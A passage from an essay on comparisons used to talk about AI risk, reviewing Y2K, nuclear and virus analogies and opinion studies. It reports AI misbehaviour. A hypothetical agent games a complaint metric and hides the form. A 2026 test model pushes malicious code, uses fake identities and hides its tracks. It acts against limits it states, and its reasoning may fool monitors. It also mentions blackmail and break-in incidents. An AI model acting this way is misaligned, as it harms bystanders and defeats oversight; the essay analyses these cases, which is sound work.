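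Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to printing. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that the press helped cause the Reformation and modern science because it kept texts fixed and multiplied them. Adrian Johns replied in 1998 that early printed books were full of errors and piracy, and that readers came to trust them only after people built institutions that made them trustworthy. The economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. But the followers of Jan Hus fought a religious war in Bohemia before Gutenberg printed anything, and China printed books for centuries without a Reformation.

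Johns's view fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because it treats institutions as decisive. But it does not imply that the transition was gentle, and the people who lived through it could not know that it would end well.

### What Y2K is evidence for

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on finding and fixing the fault. The electricity stayed on when 1 January 2000 arrived, but some systems failed. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for hours, and a laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent more than 150 of them wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

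The quiet New Year is weak evidence about how serious the fault was, because little would have gone wrong whether the fault was trivial or the repairs had worked. The experience of those who did not prepare is better evidence. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less and had hardly more trouble, and concluded that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix what failed. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem, insists that the danger was real and that the repairs prevented serious failures. Countries that started late could also use software that others had already corrected. Most likely, the fault was real, the central repairs were necessary and a good part of the spending was wasted.

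Both sides of the AI debate can cite Y2K, one as a false alarm and the other as a warning that people heeded in time. Neither comparison fits AI very well.

| Y2K | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists warned before any disaster | Specialists are warning before any disaster | Matching |
| Programmers could find the faulty line and correct it | Developers cannot reliably locate a wrong aim in a model, or remove it | Not matching |
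| Everyone knew the date | Nobody knows the date | Not matching |
| Testers could set the clock forward and watch | No test can show what a more capable future system will do | Not matching |
| The fault could not resist repair | A misaligned system might | Not matching |

The comparison between Y2K and AI fails on the features that made Y2K manageable, so Y2K is a poor reason for calm about AI. It is also a poor basis for alarmed campaigners to promise success, because money alone would not produce the same result.

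### "This time is different"

Critics of the normal-technology view reply that the past is a bad guide because AI can act and may improve itself. In *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (2026), a writer who signs as Ruby distinguishes cars, which engineers assemble from parts they can explain, from wheat and dogs, which people shaped by breeding without designing what went on inside. Ruby puts AI in the second group because developers train it instead of building it piece by piece.

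*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. If it will, people cannot move on to other work as displaced farmhands did. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, makes a related complaint about Narayanan's comments, which seem to allow that AI could do much of what people do within a few decades. Such a change could come as slowly as electricity did and still be very different from it.

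Critics of the claim that AI is different reply that people have said the same of earlier technologies. In 1964 a committee of prominent Americans warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, but American employment roughly doubled over the next four decades. The claim can also become impossible to refute if its defenders answer every precedent by imagining a system too powerful for the precedent to apply. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one critic directs suspicion at the other side, guessing that the 2025 essay is popular because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting the same.

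The claim that "this time is different" has sometimes been wrong and sometimes right. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used it as the title of their 2009 book on eight centuries of financial crises, in which optimists kept saying it to explain why a boom would not end in a crash. It would have been right about horses. Railways and the telegraph took over some of their work in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses in America kept growing because there were still other loads for them to pull. After the car and the tractor arrived, the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. A forecast based on the nineteenth-century trend would have been badly wrong.

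A comparison is more useful when the speaker says what would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor did this in 2025 when they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

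## Checking whether the comparison hides that AI can act

Y2K was manageable partly because faulty code does nothing to stop a programmer from correcting it. Most hazard comparisons involve similarly passive dangers, such as bombs, viruses, greenhouse gases and cigarettes, which cannot plan. A virus comes closest to an exception because it mutates and strains that escape a vaccine can spread, but it cannot anticipate what the vaccine's makers will do next.

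A speaker who compares AI to one of these things suggests, usually without meaning to, that AI has no plans either. A listener who accepts this can draw three conclusions from it:

1. The thing has no aims, so any harm comes from the malice or carelessness of whoever holds it.
2. Safety means keeping it away from such people, and a good lock does that.
3. If something goes wrong anyway, the holder can switch it off, because it will not object.

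This reasoning is sensible, and governments guard plutonium on much the same principles. It mostly works for the misuse of AI but much less well for misalignment.

| What the listener infers | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The danger lies in who holds it | Mostly true, since the same model can help a hospital or a hacker | False, since a careful and well-meaning holder faces the same danger |
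| Locking it up is enough | True for a model that a company keeps on its own computers, but not for one that anybody can download | Doubtful, since a useful system needs access to the world and may look for ways round its limits |
| The holder can switch it off | True until someone steals a copy | True only if the holder notices in time, and the system may make that harder |

The belief that the danger of AI comes from whoever holds it also supports racing to build it, so a campaigner who compares AI to the atomic bomb to slow development may give the audience a reason to speed it up.

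### The landlord's complaints

Suppose a landlord with 2,000 flats gives an AI agent access to the tenants' records and asks it to reduce open complaints to zero by the end of the month. The landlord wants the boilers mended. The agent can book plumbers, but closing the complaints without any repairs is faster, so it closes them all. When the tenants complain again, it moves the complaint form to a page that few of them will find.

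Nobody in this story is malicious. A lock would not have helped, because the agent used only the access the landlord gave it. The landlord could switch the agent off at any time, but is delighted to see a zero on the screen.

An ordinary fault, such as a form that crashes, stays the same until someone repairs it, but the agent adapts. If the landlord starts phoning ten tenants a week to check, the agent can keep its count at zero by making sure those ten have working boilers.

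### The test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a more serious case in the summer of 2026. In a security test, it had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts.

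In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and it did so while trying to solve the puzzle.

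The incident is strong evidence against the idea that the danger lies in who holds the system, because the holder was a government institute that exists to make AI safer. It is much weaker evidence against locks. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters against hacking to measure what the models could do, so Mythos 5 did not break out of anything. AISI has since promised tighter controls. It was also able to shut the models down, and stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and the alarm came from general security monitoring, not from anyone watching the test.

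Stronger containment would probably have prevented all this. But people want agents to send messages, change code and use websites, and an agent in a sealed network can't do any of these things.

Three months later, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation cut off from the real internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with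 all 16. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can hide this problem, because a warhead can't tell an inspector one thing and then do another.

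Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers who use these assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

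Mythos 5 was pursuing the task AISI had set, and none of this shows that it had a secret ambition. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the puzzle look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI also could not be certain when the model understood that it was dealing with real people. This is still a case of misalignment, which AISI (2026) takes to include a model's failure to respect the limits people have given it.

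### What people already picture

Hazard comparisons would matter less if everyone already thought of AI as something that acts. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They recruited about 1,000 people a month through an online survey platform, for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and got 11,790 usable answers. They grouped similar answers with software, then merged the groups by hand into 20 categories.

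| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10 percent |
| Brain | 10 percent |
| Search engine | 9 percent |
| Assistant | 8 percent |
| Robot | 8 percent |
| Computer | 7 percent |
| Library; shaper of the future | 5 percent each |
| Genie; mirror; child | 4 percent each |
| Synthesizer (someone or something that combines ingredients); teacher | 3 percent each |
| Friend; life form; animal; unexplored realm | 2 percent each |
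| God; character from folklore | 1 percent each |
| Thief | 0.5 percent |

None of the categories were bombs, viruses or asteroids, though the question was about how AI works, not its dangers. A little over a third of the answers compared AI to a tool, search engine, computer, library or mirror, which do nothing until somebody uses them. Roughly another third named something that can act by itself, such as an assistant, a child or a genie. These actors were mostly friendly, though one participant called AI a tame wolf. When the researchers scored the warmth of the language, only the thief category was cold on average.

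Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as a person rose by 34 percent and the warmth of the metaphors by 41 percent, while their competence score fell by 8 percent. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, and "computer" and "search engine" less so. People who chose warmer metaphors tended to trust AI more. Cheng and colleagues questioned different people each month, so they cannot tell whether the metaphor produces the trust or the reverse. Their data end in August 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents.

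Many listeners already think of AI as something that acts, but they picture a helpful assistant. Comparing AI to a hazard such as climate change presents a danger that can't act. Neither picture includes a capable system that works against the people it serves. Adding "and it can act" to a warning may not convey that possibility if the listener still imagines an assistant.

### What the word "autonomous" does

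Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested how people react when they learn that an AI acts for itself. Their four experiments, with 2,702 American adults, were about an invented office assistant called Corion. In the first, one group read that Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals. For example, it switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and dropped its calculations to read about wind. The other group read that Corion could do none of this.

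The description worked as intended, with people rating the independent Corion's autonomy at 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other version's at 12. Those who read about the independent version also saw AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). A difference of that size is like a 2-centimetre gap in average height between two groups of men. Support for banning advanced AI hardly differed between readers of the two versions.

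Two further experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined autonomy with *sentience*, the capacity to feel. Autonomy again raised the sense of threat without changing support for bans. The increase in threat in the larger experiment was only about a third of that in the first experiment. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in a third.

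Campaigners should not read too much into the missing effect on bans, because the questions covered such things as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, which is far from a halt to superintelligence. Corion was also harmless. It read about the weather, and its boss treated it unfairly, blaming it for a mistake and making it work overtime. People still found AI more threatening after reading about Corion, which suggests that autonomy worries them a little. Whether an account of an AI that misbehaves would also change their views on policy is a separate question. Researchers came closer to answering it in 2026 with a test of human-like wording and, in August, with focus groups.

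People who read about the independent Corion also agreed more with statements such as one that AIs deserve respect, and were more inclined to think that Corion could feel. A speaker may not want this effect, because an audience that learns to see AI as an actor may become slightly more wary of it but also slightly more reluctant to see anyone switch it off.

### The case against talk of agency

Some critics think speakers should avoid such language altogether, partly because it humanises software. When someone says that AI "wants" or "decides", listeners may assume it also has feelings and good intentions, and trust it more than they should. Cheng and colleagues share this concern and advise designers and leaders to present AI as a tool, not as a genie or a god, because warm and human-like images are associated with higher trust.

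That is good advice for someone about to rely on a chatbot's medical opinion. It has a drawback in a warning about misalignment, because a tool has no plans either. The landlord's mistake in the example was treating the agent as a tool for lowering a number.

A more serious worry is that talk of agency excuses the people responsible. "AI helped fight the pandemic" leaves out the scientists who used it, and "AI went rogue" leaves out whoever released it. The scholars Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio called this "sociotechnical blindness" in 2017. Critics can point to AISI's incident, in which people decided to open the internet connection, disable the filters and run the test without anyone watching. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point about all of that summer's incidents, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "The common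 failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A car maker could not describe its brakes that way, and a critic can fairly ask whether the phrase shifts blame from the manufacturer to the product.

But people can be responsible for things that act. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee does at work, and in English law the keeper of a tiger is liable if it hurts someone, even if the keeper was careful. The rule is strict because the tiger can act. So a speaker can describe what an AI system did and still blame the company, as long as the account includes the company.

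The remaining worry is that describing AI as able to act exaggerates its agency. A chatbot that answers a question about recipes is hardly an agent. Neither is a thermostat, which pursues a goal but does not look for another way to heat the house when someone shuts down the boiler. A model's remarks about its own wishes are also poor evidence that it has any. Records of what a system did are better evidence of agency. Mythos 5 showed agency when it responded to a public challenge by covering its tracks, whether or not it felt anything.

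### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to keep the hazard comparison and say aloud what it lacks. Each of the common source cases needs a different addition:

- **The bomb:** "It could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, and a nuclear weapon never looks for a way past its guards."
- **The virus:** "Like a new virus, it could spread before we noticed. Unlike a virus, it could read our plan for stopping it."
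- **Greenhouse gases:** "As with carbon dioxide, everyone shares the damage. But carbon dioxide doesn't behave better when someone is measuring it."
- **Cigarettes:** "Cigarette companies knew what a cigarette would do. These companies sell something that can surprise them."

The statement that AI can act belongs in the same sentence as the comparison. The crime experiments suggest that a correction in the last minute of a talk will probably come too late. A headline writer may also keep the comparison and cut the rest of the sentence.

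Another fix is to pair the hazard with something that acts, as in "Guard the model's files as you would guard enriched uranium, and supervise the running model as you would a new contractor with keys to the building." The uranium comparison covers theft and misuse, and the contractor comparison covers misalignment. The latter suits the agents of 2026, which also follow instructions, need access and sometimes cut corners to finish a job. It implies limiting access, checking the work regularly and keeping the right to end the contract. The comparison breaks down over motives, because a contractor fears losing income or going to prison. It also breaks down for superintelligence, because nobody has had to supervise a contractor far cleverer than everyone else in the building, so the alien comparison works better there.

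A pair takes longer to say than a single image, and listeners may remember only the more vivid half. Where time is short, it may be better to drop the comparison and describe what happened:

In July 2026, a British government institute gave an AI system a security puzzle. Without being told to, the system posed as several invented people to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code. The institute had left the internet connection open, and nobody was monitoring the system.

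Saying that AI is not like a bomb does not rebut this account. Its verbs describe actions the institute could find in its records, not what the system wanted or felt, and its last sentence includes the people involved. A sceptic can still object, correctly, that the filters were off and the whole thing was a test, so a speaker does well to raise both points first. One incident also can't show how often such things happen, and AISI said it could not yet tell.

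Speakers concerned only with misuse don't need to make these corrections. Someone who wants DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders can compare an AI model to a dangerous pathogen without adding that AI can act, because in misuse a person plans the harm.

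## What studies of AI comparisons have found

Few studies of opinion about AI isolate the effect of a comparison, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did by describing crime as either a beast or a virus. To test the comparison with nuclear weapons, researchers might tell one group that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and another that it could kill millions of people. Any difference between the groups' answers would then come from mentioning the weapons.

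Most researchers have not directly tested how audiences react to these comparisons. Cheng and colleagues collected comparisons people already make, and Hatz reviewed what scholars learn from nuclear history. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 British adults, covers a test of five policy messages, and FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes testing ways of talking about AI in 100 short interviews. The experiments that come closer usually change several things at once, so it matters exactly what the researchers varied.

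### Warnings about an arms race

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and included an experiment on competition with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report, explains the design. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning and both countries were spending billions on AI for such things as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

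- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

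Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with the statement about military investment by 27 percent. This does not mean that 27 percent of people turned against military AI, or that support for cooperation rose by that amount. If agreement were scored from -2 to 2 and averaged 0.8 among people who read no article, a 27 percent fall would bring the average to about 0.6, so the typical reader would still agree, a little less firmly. GovAI's text gives no starting level, so readers can't tell from it how many people changed sides.

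The article quoting Hawking included the same warning about war and had no clear effect. Perhaps Musk's words were more alarming, or Hawking's appeal to common humanity softened the message, or the difference was due to chance. The experiment also can't show how the phrase "arms race" affects people, because even the group that read no article had just read the phrase. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask whom people saw as the enemy, and Stone's argument about war language depends on that.

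Across the whole sample, support for arming faster was almost unrelated to support for cooperating (a correlation of -0.05), so many people evidently saw no conflict between the two. Those who read the Musk article were more likely to treat them as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe inferred that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the downsides of racing.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Pollsters have asked several groups whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in a July 2023 YouGov poll, but only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates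 did in 2024. None of these polls also tested a version without pandemics and nuclear war, so they can't show whether the comparison raised or lowered agreement.

Rethink Priorities came closer to an answer by showing the sentence to another 1,101 Americans, recruited online, and asking them to explain their response. Two researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

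| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36 percent |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23 percent |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22 percent |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9 percent |
| AI brings benefits | 9 percent |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5 percent |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3 percent |

About 120 people, or 11 percent of participants, gave the most common reason. Many of them objected to the comparison itself. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." The sentence says only that AI deserves priority "alongside" the other two, but these readers took it to mean that the dangers are equally large. Younger people gave this reason more often than older ones (43 percent versus 28 percent). Many named climate change, which the sentence does not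 mention.

The 2023 statement may have bothered people because it put AI beside two dangers that Americans had rated considerably worse in 2018. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey that year, about 600 people rated each of 15 possible global dangers. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives AI an average score of 2.29 for the harm it would do, well below weapons of mass destruction (3.04) and infectious diseases (2.69) and about level with climate change (2.25). Those ratings predate both Covid and ChatGPT, so the order may have changed.

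Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but adds that its data can't show that they do. Someone may deny that AI is as bad as nuclear war and still want strict rules for it. One participant who disagreed with the sentence wrote that AI needs to be "controlled, like nuclear weapons". People are also unreliable judges of their own reasons, as the students who read about crime showed. In addition, the sample did not represent the country.

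The objection that AI is not yet a threat has weakened the most. One participant in 2023 couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably, and another didn't see why people couldn't simply shut off a dangerous AI. A speaker today can answer both with the incidents of 2026, but has no similar news to offer people who think climate change matters more.

### A packet of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computing and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of published articles, and then answered more questions.

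The main test concerned human-like wording. Two groups read about the language models behind chatbots, and two read about systems that recommend films and products. Both groups in each pair read the same facts, but one group's version described the software as though it were a person. For example, one group read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

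The wording made almost no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes and calculated a *Bayes factor* for each, which measures how many times better one explanation predicts the data than another. A factor of 1 favours neither explanation, and the researchers required at least 3 before drawing a conclusion. With the two topics combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes met that threshold in favour of no effect, and the other was inconclusive. When assigning blame for harm involving AI, people who read the human-like version ranked the user, the developer and the AI much as the others did. These results are reassuring for speakers who describe what an AI system did, but the study covered only one sitting, and years of such language in the news could still have an effect.

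A fifth group of 97 people read a packet of warnings called "Doomsday". The researchers included this group to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind, and it did. The table compares its results with those of the four groups that read neutral explanations. Every scale is four points wide.

| Outcome | Warning packet, before | Warning packet, after | Change | Change in the other four groups |
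|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | -0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | 2.17 | 1.85 | -0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that people may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | -0.14 | -0.75 to -0.29 |

The rating of AI's effect on society fell by a tenth of the scale. The evidence for this fall is overwhelming (a Bayes factor of 147,324), and the question was identical in both rounds. The Bayes factor for the fall in confidence in safety testing was 37, but those questions changed between rounds. For example, people first said how far testing could remove flaws or prevent hacking, and later how far it could prevent harmful use or unexpected outcomes. The change in questions could therefore explain some of the fall. However, confidence rose in the other four groups, which answered the same two sets of questions, so the warnings probably did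 lower it.

Hou and colleagues call the result for loss of control inconclusive because the change within the warning group was small. However, agreement dropped in every group from the first set of statements to the second, which was more extreme and included one that people may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. It dropped least among those who had read the warnings, so the warnings may have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. The researchers did not test that comparison between groups.

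The packet contains the nuclear comparison alongside other material, so these figures can't show the effect of that comparison alone. The first article, adapted from a paper by the Center for AI Safety, recalls the Soviet officer who vetoed a nuclear launch in 1962 and suggests that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. It also describes a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its release, and it likens AI that hides its aims from testers to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The second article reports Hinton's departure from Google and his regrets. The third is Anthropic's account of the test in which Claude threatened blackmail.

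Any of these could have changed people's minds. The blackmail test is a strong candidate because, unlike a comparison with warheads, a system that blackmails its supervisor gives readers a direct reason to doubt safety testing. To measure the effect of the nuclear passages, the researchers would have needed another group to read the same packet without them. They had no reason to include one, because the packet was there to test their method. They also didn't ask about bans, treaties or any other policy, so their results can't show that warnings win support for one.

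### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which dangers would move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition.

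Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health scored lower, although a single message about an AI therapist explains most of the poor score for mental health. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

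Choosing the best and worst of four messages forces people to discriminate, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. But the scores are only relative. A message can come last because it doesn't appeal to people or because the others appeal even more, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The study also didn't measure opinions before and after reading, so the ranking doesn't show that a message about jobs makes people more willing to regulate superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that compulsory testing and other rules prompted by everyday harms will also help to prevent catastrophe. They concede that a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots.

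Their focus groups also qualify the result for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The themes are dangers, not comparisons, so the study can't rank nuclear weapons against pandemics as comparisons for AI. It does offer a possible reason why the nuclear comparison might work. The paper argues that people ignore dangers that have no link to their own experience. It addresses an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which roused Americans about nuclear war, by arguing that millions of viewers then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, comparing AI to nuclear weapons relies on a memory that fewer people have each year. The idea is plausible but untested, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental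 evidence for its psychological explanations in the case of AI.

### A real break-in

The strongest hint of what persuades a doubtful audience comes from small focus groups that Engagious, an American message-testing firm, held in the summer of 2026. It ran two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to record their reactions while they listened to a script. All the groups heard about present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then possible catastrophes, then six government measures.

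In the July round, the script cited the worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Details of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face emerged before the August round, and Engagious replaced the executives' worries with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm describes the persuasive effect as sizable. People who had dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible.

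This fits the advice to describe what an AI system did when a comparison would hide that the system can act. But Engagious also made other changes between the rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The firm's summary gives no scores or number of participants, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect. The rounds were also weeks apart, while AI was often in the news.

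Participants had backed all six measures in July whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The story of the break-in therefore made the danger more believable without necessarily winning new support for regulation. Greater belief in the danger may matter more to a campaigner who wants people to accept a halt, which requires them to believe in the worst case, than to one who needs votes for a testing law. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

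In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI danger, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Every kind of story raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a person killed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was invented. Ward and colleagues recommend analogies that are easy to imagine, but they did not test any. One commenter doubted that the finding applies to human extinction, because making such a story specific can make it less believable.

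### Films and Pandora's box

The break-in prompted participants in the August groups to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious notes that its script had acknowledged that the danger sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which may be partly why the films came up. Nothing suggests that the films made people take the warning less seriously. In Rethink Priorities' survey, too, only 3 percent of those who disagreed with the 2023 sentence dismissed the danger as science fiction.

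*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested film images more directly. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both claims and a fourth read neither. Separately, some participants saw pictures of Amazon's Echo and Siri's logo, some of real household robots, and some of menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. All then said how much they supported developing, funding or banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

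The average score was 2.59 for people who read only the hopeful claim, 2.41 for those who read only the frightening one, 2.55 for those who read both, and 2.50 for those who read neither. The gap between the hopeful and frightening groups (*d* = 0.17) is like a difference of just over a centimetre between the average heights of two groups of men, and neither group's score differed reliably from that of people who read neither claim. The study doesn't show that the image of Pandora's box frightens people, because no participant read the words "Pandora's box", which scholars use as a label for stories about science running out of control.

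The pictures of film machines had no clear effect by themselves. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who had read the hopeful claim and seen the Echo and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who had read the frightening claim and seen the film machines. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people in 2020 may not have known enough about AI to interpret the pictures without accompanying text. Far more people have used AI since then, so the same pictures might now have a different effect, or none.

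### AI as a second species

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young came closest to testing the idea behind the alien comparison, that AI is a rival kind of being. Their informal polls included the argument that people dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and that a "second species" with better abilities would come to dominate people.

Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, asked each person to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, then to read one of eleven arguments and estimate the chance again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, and the average starting estimate across all the polls was 24 percent.

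The arguments that raised participants' estimates most were about people misusing powerful tools, people pursuing bad ends, and the speed of change. The second species argument was in the next group, along with two others about dangerous new agents. The appeal to experts came last, perhaps because its text included the experts' estimate of around 5 percent, lower than many participants' own first estimates.

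With eleven arguments and 500 people, fewer than 50 read each one, so small differences in rank mean little. Grace and Young included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last for raising estimates. One commenter's sensible explanation was that it is a good argument about music. A result more useful to speakers came from an earlier round, in which each argument came with counterarguments and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. These numbers are very small, but the result fits the evidence on counter-frames from other subjects.

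### A test that did isolate a metaphor

Researchers have isolated the effect of a metaphor for AI, but only on how much people like a chatbot. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), participants talked to a travel-booking bot after reading one line about it. One version described the bot as modelled on a "shrewd travel executive". Other versions suggested different levels of warmth and competence, and one group read no metaphor. The bots did not differ, because hidden people typed the replies.

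People rated the bot better after using it if it had been described with a metaphor suggesting low competence, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. Warning of a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war might have the opposite effect, because a modest incident would fall short of what people had been told to expect. This is a guess, since hearing a warning is very different from using a bot. The same study design would suit AI risk well. A researcher could write one paragraph about superintelligence, vary a single line so that it mentions a warhead, a virus, an alien or makes no comparison, and ask the readers of each version what governments should do.

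The table shows how close researchers have come to testing each comparison.

| Comparison | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race with China | Not the phrase, which everyone read; only articles about the race | One of two warnings about war cut agreement with more military AI by 27 percent |
| Same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Polled, but not against a version without the comparison | 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed; many who disagreed rejected the match |
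| Power of nuclear weapons | Only inside a packet of other warnings | The packet made people rate AI as worse for society; the comparison's share is unknown |
| AI described in human-like words | Yes | Little or no effect in one sitting |
| Film villains | Yes, as pictures | No clear effect alone; lowest support when paired with a frightening claim |
| Pandora's box | No, the name was only the researchers' label | The frightening claim gave slightly less support for AI than the hopeful one, but neither differed from no claim |
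| Second species | Yes, in a small informal poll | In the middle of eleven arguments, all with small effects |
| Chatbot as a character, such as a travel executive | Yes, for ratings of the chatbot | Modest descriptions led to better ratings after use |
| Climate change, tobacco, asteroid, electricity, Y2K | No | None |

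## Testing a comparison on an audience

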